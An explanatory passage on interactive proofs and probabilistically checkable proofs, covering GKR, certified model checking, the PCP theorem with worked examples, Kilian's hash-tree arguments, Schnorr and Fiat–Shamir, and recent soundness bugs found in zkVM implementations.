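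The theorem does not directly apply to ordinary chess, because it describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, and ordinary chess has a single board and a single starting position. One of three one-line programs, printing "White wins", "Black wins" or "draw", gives the right answer instantly, although nobody knows which. A prover that had solved chess could still run the protocol, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much work that would take.

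### Making the prover efficient

Shamir's protocol can require an enormous amount of work from an honest prover. According to MIT, proving the result of a computation that uses S units of memory takes at least about 2^(S log S) steps, even if the computation itself is quick. For 100 bits of memory, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps. Sum-check alone takes much less work. Its prover needs only a constant factor more work than computing the sum without a proof (ZKProof, 2020). That work is still exponential for a formula with many variables, but other sums are much easier.

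For example, a prover might count the groups of three mutual friends in a social network of 2²⁰ people, or about a million. Each person has a 20-bit label, so the count becomes a sum over 60 variables. The prover sends three numbers in each of 60 rounds. The verifier only has to check these and read through the table of friendships, which has about 10¹² entries. Counting the groups directly would mean checking about 2 × 10¹⁷ sets of three people.

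This is a doubly efficient proof, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster still. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) gave a general method, called GKR after them, in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, the full version of a 2008 paper. The subtitle borrows J. K. Rowling's word for people without magic because the honest prover no longer needs Merlin's unlimited computing power. Soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

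GKR treats a computation as a layered circuit of gates, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. A verifier that checked only one random path down the circuit could easily miss a false output. It would ask the prover for the two values that feed into the output, check that they combine to give it, pick one at random and repeat the process down to the input. If the output is false but passes the check, at least one of the two values must be false. When only one is, the verifier has a 50% chance of picking it. If that happens at each of 20 layers, the verifier's chance of catching the prover is about one in a million.

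GKR improves on this by turning the values in each layer into a polynomial. Each gate has a label made of 0s and 1s, and the polynomial gives the gate's value at that label. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) works through a circuit whose middle layer has two gates, labelled (0, 0) and (0, 1), with values 1 and 0. The layer's polynomial is (1 − u)(1 − v). At the random point (7, 11), it equals 60, which is 9 modulo 17. If the prover falsely gave the second gate the value 1, the polynomial would become 1 − u, which is 11 modulo 17 at the same point. This one false value changes the polynomial at 256 of the 289 possible points, and with a larger prime it would change the polynomial at nearly every point.

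Let V be the polynomial for one layer and W the polynomial for the layer below. They satisfy

V(z) = Σ [add(z, a, b) · (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(z, a, b) · W(a) · W(b)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels a and b in the lower layer. The polynomials "add" and "mult" describe the wiring. At the label of a gate, "add" is 1 if that gate adds the values from a and b, and 0 otherwise, while "mult" does the same for multiplication. A claim about V at a single point is therefore a claim about a sum, and sum-check reduces it to claims about W at two random points.

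If the verifier handled these two claims separately, it would have four claims at the next layer, then eight, and so on. GKR avoids this by using the same random challenges for both, so only two claims remain after each layer. At the bottom, the claims are about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check them itself. According to MIT, the whole proof is a few kilobytes for a circuit with about a million gates in 20 layers.

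The number of layers, or depth, limits how much work the verifier can save. The verifier's running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input, but also with a power of the depth. GKR therefore works well for shallow computations, where many steps can happen at once, and much less well for long chains where each step needs the previous result. The wiring must also be regular enough for the verifier to evaluate "add" and "mult" without reading the whole circuit. The unconditional guarantee applies to the live exchange. Researchers have since found attacks on some versions that replace the verifier's challenges with the output of a hash function.

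### Certifying a model checker's answers

In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) use these ideas in a model checker. A model checker is a program that tests whether a design, such as a hardware circuit, meets its specification in every state it could reach. Engineers might ask whether a system can always return to its starting state. A design with 100 binary components has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, so model checkers often store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can represent huge truth tables.

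The program iSMC has three parts. The Solver finds the answer, and the Prover then sends the Verifier a list of the operations the Solver performed on the diagrams. The list also includes the assertions the answer depends on, such as the claim that a search stopped because it had found every relevant state. The Verifier checks the list without repeating the operations. It treats the list as a circuit, turns the circuit into polynomials, and works back from the assertions to the inputs by asking the Prover for values at random points. For example, to check that two sets of states are identical, it asks for the value of both polynomials at the same random point, then checks both answers against the rest of the circuit.

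The Prover can work quickly because the Solver has already done most of its calculations. Eszter Couillard and colleagues had earlier shown that the polynomials the Prover needs correspond to intermediate steps in building the decision diagrams. iSMC stores these steps in a form the Prover can use to answer the Verifier's questions.

Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on 53 problems from a 2025 hardware model-checking competition, keeping only those that it could finish within 15 minutes. The Verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds and was on average 33.4 times faster than the Prover, although on some problems it took almost as long as the Prover. Solving and proving together took on average twice as long as solving alone. With calculations modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. Choosing a larger prime or repeating the check lowers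 that chance.

iSMC's Solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that does not certify its answers. The main reason is that iSMC lacks a fast operation on decision diagrams that nobody yet knows how to certify directly. The Verifier's running time depends on the length of the list of operations, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

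A more efficient variant of the protocol weakens the guarantee. The standard version works from the assertions back to the inputs, so the Prover has to keep every diagram the Solver builds. The variant works forward from the inputs, so the program can discard diagrams as it goes. Together with other improvements, it reduced memory use by a factor of 16 on average relative to an implementation of the earlier protocol. But it reveals random points before the Prover has sent the polynomials they test. As in the worked example, a prover that knows a challenge in advance can choose a false polynomial that passes.

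The variant is therefore sound only if the Prover stores nothing between questions. Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for software that may contain mistakes but is not designed to deceive, especially if its code is public and others can check that it keeps no such memory. A user who suspects the server of cheating would need the standard version.

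## Checking a long proof by reading a few bits

The memory-saving variant of iSMC is sound only if the prover stores nothing between questions. A written list of answers to every question the verifier could ask meets this condition, because the prover can't adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. Goldreich describes a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, as a prover without a memory. A PCP is a written proof encoded so that reading a few randomly chosen bits exposes a false claim with a fixed probability.

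Wu's *PCP (i)* turns the protocol for telling two graphs apart into a PCP. For every possible graph on the same vertices, the prover writes down one bit, naming G₀ or G₁. The verifier tosses its coin and relabels a graph as before, but looks up the answer in this table. The soundness error is the same as in the live version, but for graphs with 20 vertices, the table needs 2¹⁹⁰ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved the PCP theorem, which shows that much shorter proofs are enough for every claim in NP.

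### What the theorem guarantees

*A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for three-colouring, and other NP claims can be translated into three-colouring claims. Given a graph with n vertices, the verifier tosses at most a fixed multiple of log n coins, written O(log n). It uses them to pick O(1) positions in the proof, a number that doesn't grow with n, and reads only the bits at those positions. The proof's length is polynomial in n. If the graph has a three-colouring, some proof makes the verifier accept every time. If it has none, the verifier rejects every proof with at least a fixed probability.

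The number of coins limits the proof's length. If the verifier tosses r coins and reads q bits, it can reach at most q × 2^r positions, and the prover can leave out the rest. With 3 log₂ n coins, for example, the limit is q × n³ positions. Repeating the test makes errors rarer, and Goldreich notes that the number of bits the verifier must read for a soundness error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε), however long the proof is. As in sum-check, the prover must not be able to predict the coin tosses.

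The theorem applies to any formal proof of a formal statement. A computer can turn a formal proof of N lines into a colouring of a graph, as before, and then turn the colouring into a PCP whose length is polynomial in N. An ordinary journal proof must first be written in a formal language. Even then, the verifier checks only that the formal statement has a proof, and someone else must judge whether the statement means what its author intended.

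The theorem limits how much of the proof the verifier reads, but the verifier still has to read the whole graph and do calculations on it, which takes polynomial time. László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Szegedy had shown in 1991 how to reduce this time to a power of log n, provided that the claim is also written in an error-correcting code.

### A complete example with three variables

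The simplest PCP for all of NP concerns systems of quadratic equations in variables that are 0 or 1, with addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is NP-complete. A computer can translate any procedure for checking a witness into a circuit, and then translate each gate into an equation. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes c = ab. The equations need products such as ab because a computer can quickly solve a system without them by Gaussian elimination.

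*The PCP Theorem in Lean* uses a system of two equations, x = 1 and xy + z = 0. Suppose the prover has the solution x = y = z = 1. It first writes the Hadamard code, a table that lists the sum of the variables in each of the eight subsets. The second row below shows how the table would change if y were 0.

| Variables in the set | none | x | y | z | x, y | x, z | y, z | x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
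| Entry if x = y = z = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Entry if x = z = 1 and y = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover then encodes the nine products xx, xy, xz, yx and so on in the same way. Nine products have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, so this second table has 512 bits and the two tables together have 520. *PCP based on Linearity Testing* (Hansen and Rasmussen, 2010) gives the full procedure for checking such a pair of tables.

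The verifier first checks that each table is close to a Hadamard encoding, using the linearity test of Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld. It picks two sets at random and reads their entries and the entry for the set of items that belong to exactly one of them. Items in both sets cancel out, so in a Hadamard encoding the first two entries add up to the third. For example, the entries for {x, y} and {y, z} must add up to the entry for {x, z}. If the eight-bit table has exactly one wrong entry, and it isn't the entry for the empty set, 18 of the 64 possible choices of two sets expose the error.

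Katz (2008), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, proves that if a table differs from the nearest genuine encoding in a fraction ε of its entries, the test rejects it with probability at least ε. The proof gives every genuine encoding a score, the fraction of entries where it agrees with the table minus the fraction where it disagrees. The probability of passing is one half plus half the sum of the cubes of these scores. Because the squares of the scores add up to 1, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the highest score, which is 1 − 2ε. The table therefore passes with probability at most 1 − ε.

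A table that passes may still have a few wrong entries, and a cheating prover could put them exactly where the later tests need to look. The verifier therefore finds the entries it needs indirectly, by a method called self-correction. To find the entry for a set A, it picks a random set R, reads the entries for R and for the set of items in exactly one of A and R, and adds the two. In a genuine encoding, the sum is the entry for A. Each position it reads is random on its own, so the prover can't know where to put the wrong entries. If one entry in 48 is wrong, the sum is wrong at most one time in 24.

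Next, the verifier checks that the second table encodes the products of the values encoded in the first. It picks two random sets of variables, such as {x, y} and {y, z}. Since (x + y)(y + z) = xy + xz + yy + yz, the product of the first table's entries for the two sets must equal the second table's entry for that sum of products. If the second table encodes anything else, the check fails for at least a quarter of the possible choices. The differences between the encoded values and the true products form a square grid with at least one nonzero entry. Adding the columns selected by one set gives a column that is not all zeros at least half the time. When it does, adding that column's entries in the rows selected by the other set gives a nonzero total half the time, and the check fails.

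Finally, the verifier checks the equations. Suppose the prover falsely claims to have satisfied a third equation as well, y + z = 1. The first two equations force y and z to be equal, so the three have no solution. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, then adds the included equations. The second and third add to xy + y = 1, because the two z's cancel. The left side corresponds to a single entry in the second table, since yy = y. With x = y = z = 1, that entry is 0 instead of 1, so the verifier rejects. Half of the possible sums include the false equation. If several equations are false, a sum is wrong when it includes an odd number of them, which also happens exactly half the time.

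Katz uses only the table of products, which already contains x, y and z as xx, yy and zz. The verifier then reads 3 bits to test linearity, 6 to check the products and 2 to check the equations. With these 11 bits, the verifier catches a false claim with probability at least 1/48, whatever the prover has written. Repeating the test 657 times takes 7,227 reads and brings the soundness error below one in a million. Katz did not try to find the best constants.

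For three variables this is pointless, because the verifier could try all eight settings. For 100 variables the verifier would still need only 7,227 reads, but the table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

### Why one error shows up everywhere

If an ordinary proof has a million lines and one is false, a reader who checks ten lines at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the false one. The colouring protocol has a similar weakness, because a fault may affect only one edge.

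The Hadamard code spreads any change in the solution across many entries. In the example, changing y alters all four entries whose sets contain y, which is half of the table. The encodings of any two different solutions differ in exactly half of their entries, however many variables there are. If a cheating prover writes a table that is far from every genuine encoding, the linearity test will probably catch it. Otherwise, the table is close to the encoding of one particular set of values, and these values must break a rule that the later tests check.

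Adding up a random selection of the equations spreads errors in the same way. If one equation in a million is false, checking ten individual equations will almost certainly miss it, but half of all possible sums will be false.

### Making the proof short

Polynomials give much shorter encodings than the Hadamard code, and two different polynomials of low degree also disagree almost everywhere. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *The PCP Theorem*, describe two early PCPs of this kind. Babai and colleagues needed a number of reads proportional to (log n)³. Uriel Feige and colleagues reduced this to log n × log log n, but their proofs were slightly longer than polynomial. When n is a million, these formulas give about 8,000 and 86, ignoring constant factors.

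Arora and Shmuel Safra then introduced composition, which combines two PCPs. An outer PCP needs only a few reads, but each one returns a long block of bits. The verifier uses an inner PCP to check that the blocks would have passed the outer test, without reading them in full. The inner PCP checks far less data, so its encoding can be longer relative to that data. Arora, Lund and colleagues composed PCPs twice, using the Hadamard code for the smallest claims. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a similar construction in which each equation has only about a power of log log n variables. Even an exponentially long encoding of so few variables is shorter than n when n is large.

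Irit Dinur found a very different proof in 2005, called gap amplification. It starts with a set of constraints, such as the edges of a graph to be coloured. If the claim is false, some fraction of the constraints must fail, perhaps only one in a million. This fraction is called the "gap". Each round of Dinur's procedure at least doubles the gap until it reaches a fixed level, while increasing the number of constraints by only a constant factor.

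To do this, it gives each vertex a longer label that also proposes colours for nearby vertices. Each new constraint then checks the old constraints along a short walk through the graph. A single failed constraint lies on many of these walks, so it makes many new constraints fail. Composition shortens the labels again before the next round. If one constraint in a million fails at the start, the process takes about 20 rounds, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. The final proof therefore has polynomial length.

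Researchers have kept looking for simpler proofs. *Ideals, Macaulay Bases, and PCPs* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2025) uses one composition, and their 2026 proof uses none. The 2026 proof arranges the vertices in a grid. For example, a million vertices fit into five dimensions with 20 points along each side. The prover finds a polynomial whose value at each vertex is that vertex's colour, and encodes its values over a much larger grid. The three colours are the cube roots of 1, so the polynomial's cube minus 1 must be zero at every vertex. A similar formula checks that the ends of each edge have different colours.

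The verifier must also check that the table contains a polynomial of low degree. The prover supplies a separate polynomial for every line through the large grid, and the verifier compares one of these with the main table at a random point. Further encodings, related to the Hadamard code, let the verifier make all these comparisons by reading a constant number of bits. Amireddy and colleagues give full instructions for the prover and the verifier in about a page each. Troy Lee has formalised the proof in Lean.

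PCPs can be only slightly longer than ordinary proofs. *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (2019) uses a related kind of proof that can also be checked with a constant number of reads. For a property that a computer can verify in about t steps, the proof is about t times a power of log t long.

### Reading three bits

Johan Håstad showed that three bits are enough. The verifier picks three positions, adds the bits modulo 2 and compares the result with the expected value. According to Wu, for any small number ε, some version of this test accepts a correct proof with probability at least 1 − ε and a false claim with probability at most ½ + ε. If ε is 0.001, repeating the test 20 times uses 60 bits and reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to just under one in a million. A correct proof passes all 20 tests about 98 per cent of the time.

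This test has to reject some correct proofs unless P equals NP. If a correct proof always passed, its bits would solve a system of linear equations, and the verifier could determine without the prover whether a solution exists. Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes verifiers that read three bits and always accept correct proofs, but they must use a different test.

Håstad's result also shows how hard some problems are to solve approximately. Each sequence of coin tosses gives one condition on a few bits of the proof, and the fraction of these conditions that the proof satisfies is its chance of passing. For example, a formula may consist of conditions that each require at least one of three terms to be true. Setting the variables at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always beat that fraction by a fixed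 margin, even when some setting satisfies every condition.

### Questioning provers separately

PCPs grew partly out of another way to stop a prover from adapting its answers. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson let the verifier question two provers, which can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. Goldreich compares this to police interviewing suspects separately. Neither prover sees the other's questions, so the verifier can ask them related questions and compare their answers.

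Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that this method works for every claim in NEXP, a result written MIP = NEXP. NEXP resembles NP, but its witnesses can be exponentially long, so a polynomial-time verifier could not read one in full. Researchers then adapted the method to the shorter witnesses of NP, which led to the PCP theorem.

Separated provers can convince a verifier of even more claims if they share entangled quantum particles, which let them correlate their answers in ways that advance planning cannot. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that the verifier can then check any claim in the class RE, such as the claim that a given computer program eventually stops. This result is written MIP* = RE. A record of the program running until it stops would be a witness, but no general method can bound its length in advance. In both results, soundness depends on the verifier preventing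 the provers from communicating.

### Turning a PCP into a short argument

A PCP may be far too long to send, even though the verifier reads only a few bits of it. If the prover waited for the list of positions and sent only those bits, it could make them up to pass the test. In 1992 Kilian found a way to make the prover commit to the whole PCP with one short message. The method uses a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of, for example, 256 bits.

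1. The verifier chooses a hash function.
2. The prover hashes the bits of the PCP in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value is left. It sends this value, called the root of the hash tree.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends them to the prover. They determine which positions it wants to read.
4. The prover sends the bits at those positions. For each one, it also sends the neighbouring values that the verifier needs to recompute the path up to the root.
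5. The verifier checks that every path leads to the root it received earlier, and then applies the PCP test to the bits.

Suppose the PCP has 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, and the verifier reads 60 of them. The path for each bit needs about 40 values of 32 bytes, so the prover sends about 77 kilobytes.

The PCP itself is sound against any prover, but the hash tree adds an assumption. A hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so some different inputs must have the same hash. A prover that could find such a pair, called a collision, might be able to open the same position as either 0 or 1. Kilian's protocol is therefore an argument, meaning that it is sound only if the prover lacks the computing power to find collisions. Silvio Micali later removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages by also using a hash function to produce the verifier's coin tosses.

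Current systems still use hash trees, though often with different encodings. One such system is VEIL, developed by the company Succinct. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues report in *VEIL* that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 mostly wrote the proofs of the system's security properties under human supervision, and that Lean has checked those proofs. People must still check that the Lean statements match the published paper and the software.

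### What the reader of a few bits knows

A reader who applies Håstad's test to the PCP of a theorem might find the bits 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 2, as expected. These bits are not a step in the original reasoning. A typical bit of the Hadamard code is the sum of about half the values in the solution, so it mixes information from all parts of the proof. After enough repetitions, the reader has excellent grounds for believing that the theorem has a proof, but has seen no idea that might help prove another theorem.

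A failed test doesn't locate the mistake either. If the linearity test fails, the table could be a genuine encoding with some damaged entries, or it could be meaningless. If the test of the equations fails, at least one equation in the sum may be false, but the sum typically includes half of all the equations. The verifier could find a false equation by testing smaller and smaller groups, but this requires more reads and works only if the table is close to a genuine encoding. By contrast, a program that reads a formal proof in full can report the first line that fails.

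The encoded proof still contains the original solution. To recover y, the verifier uses self-correction to find the entry for the set {y} with two reads. It can recover every other variable the same way, repeating the reads to make errors unlikely. According to lecture notes from TIFR, this decoding works only when the table is close to a genuine encoding, which a separate test must establish.

The short PCPs of Amireddy and colleagues have a similar property. Any proof that the verifier is unlikely enough to reject must be close to the encoding of a valid three-colouring. When the statement being checked is a theorem, the colouring encodes a formal proof, which someone could recover and study. How much they would understand depends on the formal proof.

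A patient reader can also remove the remaining doubt without decoding anything. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that a computer can run the verifier on every possible sequence of coin tosses, because a logarithmic number of tosses gives only polynomially many sequences. If the verifier accepts every time, the claim is certainly true, but the reader still has no explanation of why.

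The prover could instead supply the original witness alongside the encoded one. Katz describes a PCP of proximity, in which the verifier also compares a random bit of the witness with the corresponding decoded bit. The reader can then study the witness, but the test shows only that it is close to a correct one. A formal proof with one false line in a million could easily pass if the encoded version contained the corrected line.

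In Kilian's protocol, the verifier receives only the root, a few bits and the values along their paths. It can't recover the original proof from these, so a reader who wants to know why the theorem holds has to ask the prover for the rest.

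## Turning a private exchange into a proof that others can check

A record of Kilian's protocol, like one of the colouring protocol, would not convince an outsider. The prover and verifier might have agreed on the questions beforehand, or one person might have written the whole record. A proof is transferable if it can convince a third party who took no part in producing it. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to make many interactive proofs transferable by replacing the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function. Much of today's proof software uses this method, and therefore depends on assumptions that a live exchange may not need.

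### Proving knowledge of a secret number

Claus Schnorr's 1989 protocol works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. In this example, the modulus 23 and the number 2 are public. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The prover's secret is the exponent 7, and the prover's public value is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

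1. The prover picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 4, and sends the commitment 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, in this case 5.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number. This gives 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, so it sends the remainder modulo 11, which is 6.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁶ equals 16 × 13⁵ modulo 23. Both are 18, so it accepts.

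The response doesn't reveal the secret, because the random number makes every response from 0 to 10 equally likely. Finding 7 directly from 13 means solving a discrete logarithm problem. That takes at most 11 guesses here, but practical systems often use elliptic curves with about 2²⁵⁶ points. The best published general attacks on those curves take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

The prover is showing that it knows which power of 2 equals 13 modulo 23, not just that such a power exists. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. The definition requires an efficient program, called an extractor, that can recover the secret from any prover that convinces the verifier often enough. The extractor works by rewinding the prover. Suppose the extractor resets the prover to the moment after the prover sent 16, and this time sends the challenge 9. The response is 4 + 9 × 7 = 67, or 1 modulo 11. Raising the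 challenge by 4 has lowered the response by 5, so four times the secret equals −5, or 6, modulo 11, which means the secret is 7.

A prover that could answer two different challenges for one commitment could therefore work out the secret. Without the secret, it can prepare for only one of the 11 challenges and passes with probability 1/11. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, one round is enough. The prover must never use a random number twice, because anyone who saw both responses could calculate the secret the same way the extractor does.

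### Why the record convinces nobody else

A forger who doesn't know the secret can produce exactly the same record by working backwards. The forger first picks the challenge 5 and the response 6, then calculates the commitment that fits them. This is 2⁶ divided by 13⁵, which is 18 divided by 4 modulo 23. Dividing by 4 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 6, since 4 × 6 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. 18 × 6 = 108 leaves a remainder of 16, so the commitment is 16.

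There are 121 pairs of challenge and response, and exactly one commitment fits each pair. A real exchange with an honest verifier produces each of the 121 records with equal probability, and so does the forger. Even a reader with unlimited computing power could not tell a real record from a forged one. The live verifier has better evidence than the reader because it received the commitment before it chose the challenge.

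The prover can therefore deny that the exchange took place, a property called deniability. For example, an employee could prove to a journalist that they hold a company's secret key, without leaving the journalist anything that would convince the company that the exchange happened.

Deniability depends on how the verifier picks the challenge. Suppose the journalist secretly computes it by applying a well-known hash function to the employee's commitment. The forger's method now fails, because the hash of the forged commitment will almost certainly not match the challenge. The record therefore becomes evidence, and the employee cannot tell, because the challenge looks like a random number. The protocol can prevent this by making the verifier commit to its challenge before it sees the prover's commitment.

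### The Fiat–Shamir transform

Fiat and Shamir used the same trick openly. Their transform lets the prover compute the challenge itself.

1. The prover picks its random number, 4, and computes the commitment 16.
2. It applies a public hash function to the claim, which consists of 23, 2 and 13, together with the commitment. Suppose that the result is 5 modulo 11.
3. It computes the response to this challenge, 6.
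4. It publishes the commitment and the response.
5. Any reader recomputes the hash, gets 5 and makes the same check as the live verifier.

In a protocol with several rounds, the prover computes each challenge by hashing everything that comes before it. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, defines this as the system's public parameters, the public input and all messages up to that point. If the prover also includes a document in the hash, the proof becomes a digital signature on that document. The widely used signature scheme Ed25519 works this way.

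The transform suits only open-coin protocols, so it would not work for the protocol that tells two graphs apart.

Any number of readers can now check the proof at any time, without trusting each other or the prover. Philosophers call mathematical proofs "transferable" in a related sense. The prover loses deniability, because nobody without the secret could feasibly have written the proof. Soundness also weakens. Live sum-check is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but once a hash function supplies the challenges, such a prover could search for a message that produces a favorable challenge. The transformed protocol is therefore an argument, which means it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

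### How often a cheater can try

A cheating prover is caught the first time it fails in a live exchange. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, it can make as many attempts as it likes in private and publish only one that succeeds. In the small example, it guesses a challenge, forges a commitment to fit and checks whether the hash matches the guess. This takes about 11 attempts on average.

If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, at least one of q attempts succeeds with probability at most qε. Twenty rounds of Blum's round-trip protocol have a soundness error of 2⁻²⁰, which is good enough for most live exchanges. If the prover sends all 20 commitments together and one hash supplies all 20 challenges, a cheater needs about a million attempts, which take one second at a million hashes per second. With 40 rounds, a cheater computing a billion hashes per second would need about 18 minutes. With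 128 rounds, the same machine would need around 10²² years, and a cheater who gave up after 2⁵⁰ attempts, or 13 days, would have had about a one in 3 × 10²³ chance of success.

Hashing the rounds one after another would be insecure here, because the cheater could retry the first round until it got a convenient challenge, then do the same for the second, and finish all 20 in about 40 attempts. Fenzi (2026) notes in *How to prove more false statements* that the standard security proof requires "state-restoration soundness", which means the live protocol must stay sound even if the prover can return the verifier to an earlier state and try again. Sum-check with a large enough prime meets this condition, because a cheater has almost no chance of getting a convenient challenge in any round.

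### Writing a proof for one reader

In 1996 Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced designated-verifier proofs, which restore deniability to a written proof. The prover shows that it knows either its own secret or the intended reader's secret key, without showing which.

To do this, the prover runs Schnorr's protocol for both secrets at once and forges the half for the secret it doesn't know. The two challenges must add up to the hash of both commitments. Suppose the prover forges the half for the reader's key with a challenge of 9, and the hash is 5. The other challenge must then be 7, since 9 + 7 leaves a remainder of 5 modulo 11. The prover could not have arranged in advance for that challenge to be 7, so it needs its own secret to answer it.

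The intended reader knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the prover knows the other secret. Other people can't conclude this, because the reader could have used its key to write an identical proof, forging the half about the other secret. But anyone who steals the reader's key can write proofs that the reader will accept. And if outsiders know that the reader can't use its own key, perhaps because a sealed device holds it, the proof convinces them too.

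### What the random oracle model leaves out

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, which returns a random output for each new input and the same output to everyone who queries that input again. The oracle acts like an honest verifier whose challenges anyone can look up afterwards.

A real hash function is a short public program. Ciobotaru and colleagues say that cryptographers have no general proof, based on a well-studied hard problem, that transformed protocols are sound, although they have proofs for special cases and believe the protocols are secure in practice. In the early 2000s, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai designed a protocol that is secure when run interactively but insecure when transformed with any real hash function. The protocol was so artificial that designers could reasonably ignore it.

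In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found an attack on a much more natural protocol based on GKR, the layered-circuit method. A circuit might be designed to output two zeros if it finds no errors. The verifier turns outputs a and b into the polynomial a(1 − v) + bv and checks that it is zero at a random point v. If either output is not zero, the polynomial is zero at no more than one point, so the check will almost certainly fail.

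But the circuit can contain the hash function. Suppose it computes the challenge r, then outputs r and r − 1. These can't both be zero, but at v = r the polynomial is r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r, which is always zero, so the verifier accepts the false claim that both outputs are zero. The challenge also depends on the description of the circuit and on the prover's commitment to the input, so in the real attack the circuit must reconstruct these too. The random oracle model can't represent this attack, because no circuit can contain a random oracle.

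Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it still computes the same function but lets a cheater prove a false output. Security therefore depends on how a program is written as well as on what it computes. Many systems use proofs that check other proofs, which requires computing the hash function, so banning programs that contain it would rule these proofs out.

Fenzi extended the attack to systems in which the prover supplies a program and software converts it into a list of equations, each with a single multiplication. If the conversion is flexible enough, a cheater that controls the program can make the equations depend on the challenge. Variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora are vulnerable. Fenzi also proved that computing the first challenge from the finished equations instead of from the program prevents the attack.

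Neither result directly breaks the systems that people use. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) calls the circumstances of the 2025 attack "highly contrived" and does not expect it to lead to practical attacks. He also says it makes general security proofs for the transform impossible. The cheater has to write or alter the program whose result it is proving, so a verifier is much safer choosing an ordinary program itself than accepting programs from strangers.

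### Leaving something out of the hash

Programming errors have done more immediate damage. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), the security company OtterSec's account of its own research, describes the same mistake in six systems. Most were zkVMs, which prove that a program ran correctly. In all six, the prover could choose some value after learning challenges that should have depended on it.

| System | Values missing from the hash | Date of fix |
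|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals for sum-check | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Claimed subtotals for a check that must add up to zero | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's public data, including its output | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public input and claimed result | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Starting values for checks on memory and lookups | 5 March 2026 |

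A cheater could use such a gap in the earlier sum-check example, whose true total is 12. To save space, Jolt's prover leaves one coefficient out of each message, and the verifier works it out from the previous claim. Suppose a cheating prover leaves out the coefficient of X each time and changes the constant in its first message from 1 to 5. Suppose also that the challenges are still 2, 3 and 6, and that the hash doesn't cover the claimed total, C. After filling in the missing coefficients, the verifier gets a final value of 36C − 602, which must equal 46 modulo 101. The prover solves this equation for C, claims a total of 18 and passes every check. If the hash had covered C, choosing 18 would have changed the challenges.

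Attacking the other systems took slightly different algebra. In Ceno, the cheater had to solve a quadratic equation. In Binius64, the cheater had to satisfy one 128-bit equation but could choose hundreds of bits, so many false inputs would usually work. With errors like these, OtterSec could produce accepted proofs of impossible claims, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample.

Each repair took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec suggests several reasons why the mistake is common. Academic papers usually describe the live protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. Programmers working on one part of a system may assume that another part does the hashing. Every hash takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip values that seem safe to leave out. Ordinary tests use an honest prover, so they don't reveal the problem.

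Ciobotaru and colleagues describe a related error in a verifier that auditors examined in September 2023, before its release. The hash covered the public statement but omitted two of the prover's last messages. By solving two linear equations, a cheater could find values for those messages that would make the verifier accept a false claim every time.

AI tools now help find such bugs. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their company's AI auditor found a serious one in OpenVM, another zkVM. The proof system itself was sound, but a library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a cheater could forge results for any program that relied on that check. People confirmed the finding, and OpenVM's developers fixed the bug.

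### A conjecture that shortened proofs

Even correct software may have a larger soundness error than its designers believed. Many arguments that use hash trees encode data with Reed–Solomon codes, which list a polynomial's values at more points than are needed to determine the polynomial.

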